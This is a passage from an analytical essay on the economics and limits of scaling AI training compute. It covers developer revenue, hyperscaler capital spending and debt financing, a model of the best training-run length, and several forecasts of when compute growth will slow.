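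Those customers now pay for much of the computing. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion by August 2026, and that Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's revenue was therefore well above its computing bill. Carey's method leaves out this income because it treats a training run as a research expense that must fit within a fixed budget.

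Future commitments are much larger than current bills. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about 20 years of spending at the third-quarter rate and six times the $131 billion the company had on hand. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

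The companies that build most of the data centres are spending even more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the 2026 plans of those four companies and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at up to $828 billion. Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion, more than Carey's limit for the US government. These budgets cover much besides AI training, including warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

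### Borrowing against future revenue

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from operations was growing 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

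Epoch AI projected from trends that Alphabet's capital investment would exceed the cash from its operations in early 2027, and that Meta's would do so in the third quarter of that year. But Quiroz-Gutierrez found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI notes that the big cloud companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they need outside money to keep increasing their investment. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, while Amazon sold bonds.

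AI developers can also borrow through their suppliers. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and must cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%.

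Google provides similar support for about $15 billion of loans to build five data centres for Anthropic's use. These arrangements help explain how Anthropic could start such a large building programme before its revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

Financial regulators see the same kind of borrowing as a danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Broadcom's guarantee is an example of circular financing, because a supplier takes on risk so that a customer can buy its products.

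Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks this demand for capital may be raising interest rates for other borrowers worldwide, and expects the industry to need even more of it in 2027.

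Epoch AI and the Bank could both be right. Lenders are willing to fund the next data centres, but that depends on expected revenue, which investors can revise within days. Carey expected spending to stop at a fixed ceiling, but a loss of confidence could stop it well below any such ceiling, at a time nobody could calculate from GDP.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer runs have their own limit, which would apply even if money were unlimited. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and cannot change its chips or methods once training starts. Starting earlier gives more training time but means using worse chips and methods. If their combined rate of improvement is g, a run of d years achieves

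**useful training ∝ d × e^(−gd)**

This is greatest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI uses annual improvements of 1.35-fold for chips and threefold for algorithms, so g = ln(1.35 × 3), or about 1.4. The best run length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If a run would take longer than that, the developer would get a better model by starting later.

Better algorithms shorten the best length for a training run much more than better chips do. If chips alone improved, the best length would be more than three years. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain input. A developer who could adopt new methods partway through a run would have less reason to keep it short. The estimate leaves out growing budgets because developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress. If they couldn't, and purchases grew 2.5-fold a year, the best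 length would be only about five months.

If runs keep lengthening at the same rate, Epoch AI expects the largest language-model runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites, but they would have to pay for the extra chips. At current price-performance, hardware budgets would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold to keep up fivefold growth without longer runs.

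### What remains as each source stops

Epoch AI measures fivefold annual growth in training compute. The table divides out each source of that growth in turn to show how much depends on spending. The third row assumes hardware budgets grow 1.7-fold a year, like the cloud companies' recent capital spending.

| What still grows | Growth factor | Years for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware budgets, run length and price-performance | 5 | 1.4 |
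| Hardware budgets and price-performance | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Hardware budgets at 1.7× a year and price-performance | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Price-performance only | 1.35–1.49 | 6–8 |

Compute growth would slow severely if budgets stopped growing, but only fairly mildly if training runs stopped getting longer. Forecasters expect budget growth to come close to stopping. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. The consensus forecast then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If that is right, budgets would stop growing soon after runs stop getting longer.

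Growth in the total stock of computing would slow more gradually, because flat spending still adds new chips to those already installed. If annual additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stayed constant, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, ignoring retired chips. Its growth would gradually approach 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which price-performance improves.

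Developers could also give a larger share of their research computing to final training runs. Raising that share from 10% to 50% would make a run five times larger, a one-time gain equal to one year of growth at the current rate.

### Projections of the next slowdown

Recent forecasts focus more on how quickly companies can build data centres and chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that investors prefer to increase spending in steps, checking the returns before going further, and that each step takes longer than the last. A developer can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately, but a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four or five.

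The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to this wait. OpenAI's stock of computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with the delays. But the essay also notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of a year.

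Construction had not slowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of more than threefold a year. Training runs seem to have lagged, since the largest known run still dates from July 2025. The essay had predicted instead that runs would keep growing fivefold for a year or two after growth in the overall stock slowed.

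A lack of hardware probably doesn't explain this. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has an estimated capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 GPUs. At a third of peak speed, it would take about four months to perform the 5 × 10^27 FLOP run that was due by December 2026. Its owner has rented part of it to Anthropic, and developers may have found better uses for that much computing than a single run.

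OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. If their computing grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as total production. Continuing to grow fourfold a year would then require worldwide AI investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

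Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, arguing that growth could continue until 2030, when the largest models would use about a thousand times as much compute as those of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Such spending could be worthwhile if AI automates a significant part of the economy. Developers' revenue was tripling each year, and at that rate it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together had already passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by August 2026, so the revenue projection looks stronger than when Epoch AI made it. However, *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

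*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the progress made in the six years or so after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. A slowdown of that size would reduce fivefold annual growth to 1.5- to 1.7-fold, little more than price-performance alone provides.

In all of these forecasts, AI progress would slow but not stop when budgets level off, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. How much it would slow depends partly on whether finding better algorithms requires more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that it does. They study the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and conclude that its growth rate must be proportional to the growth rate of compute. In their model, if compute growth fell from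 fivefold to 1.49-fold, task length would grow at about a quarter of its previous rate. The slowdown would be milder if researchers could find better algorithms without ever-larger experiments.
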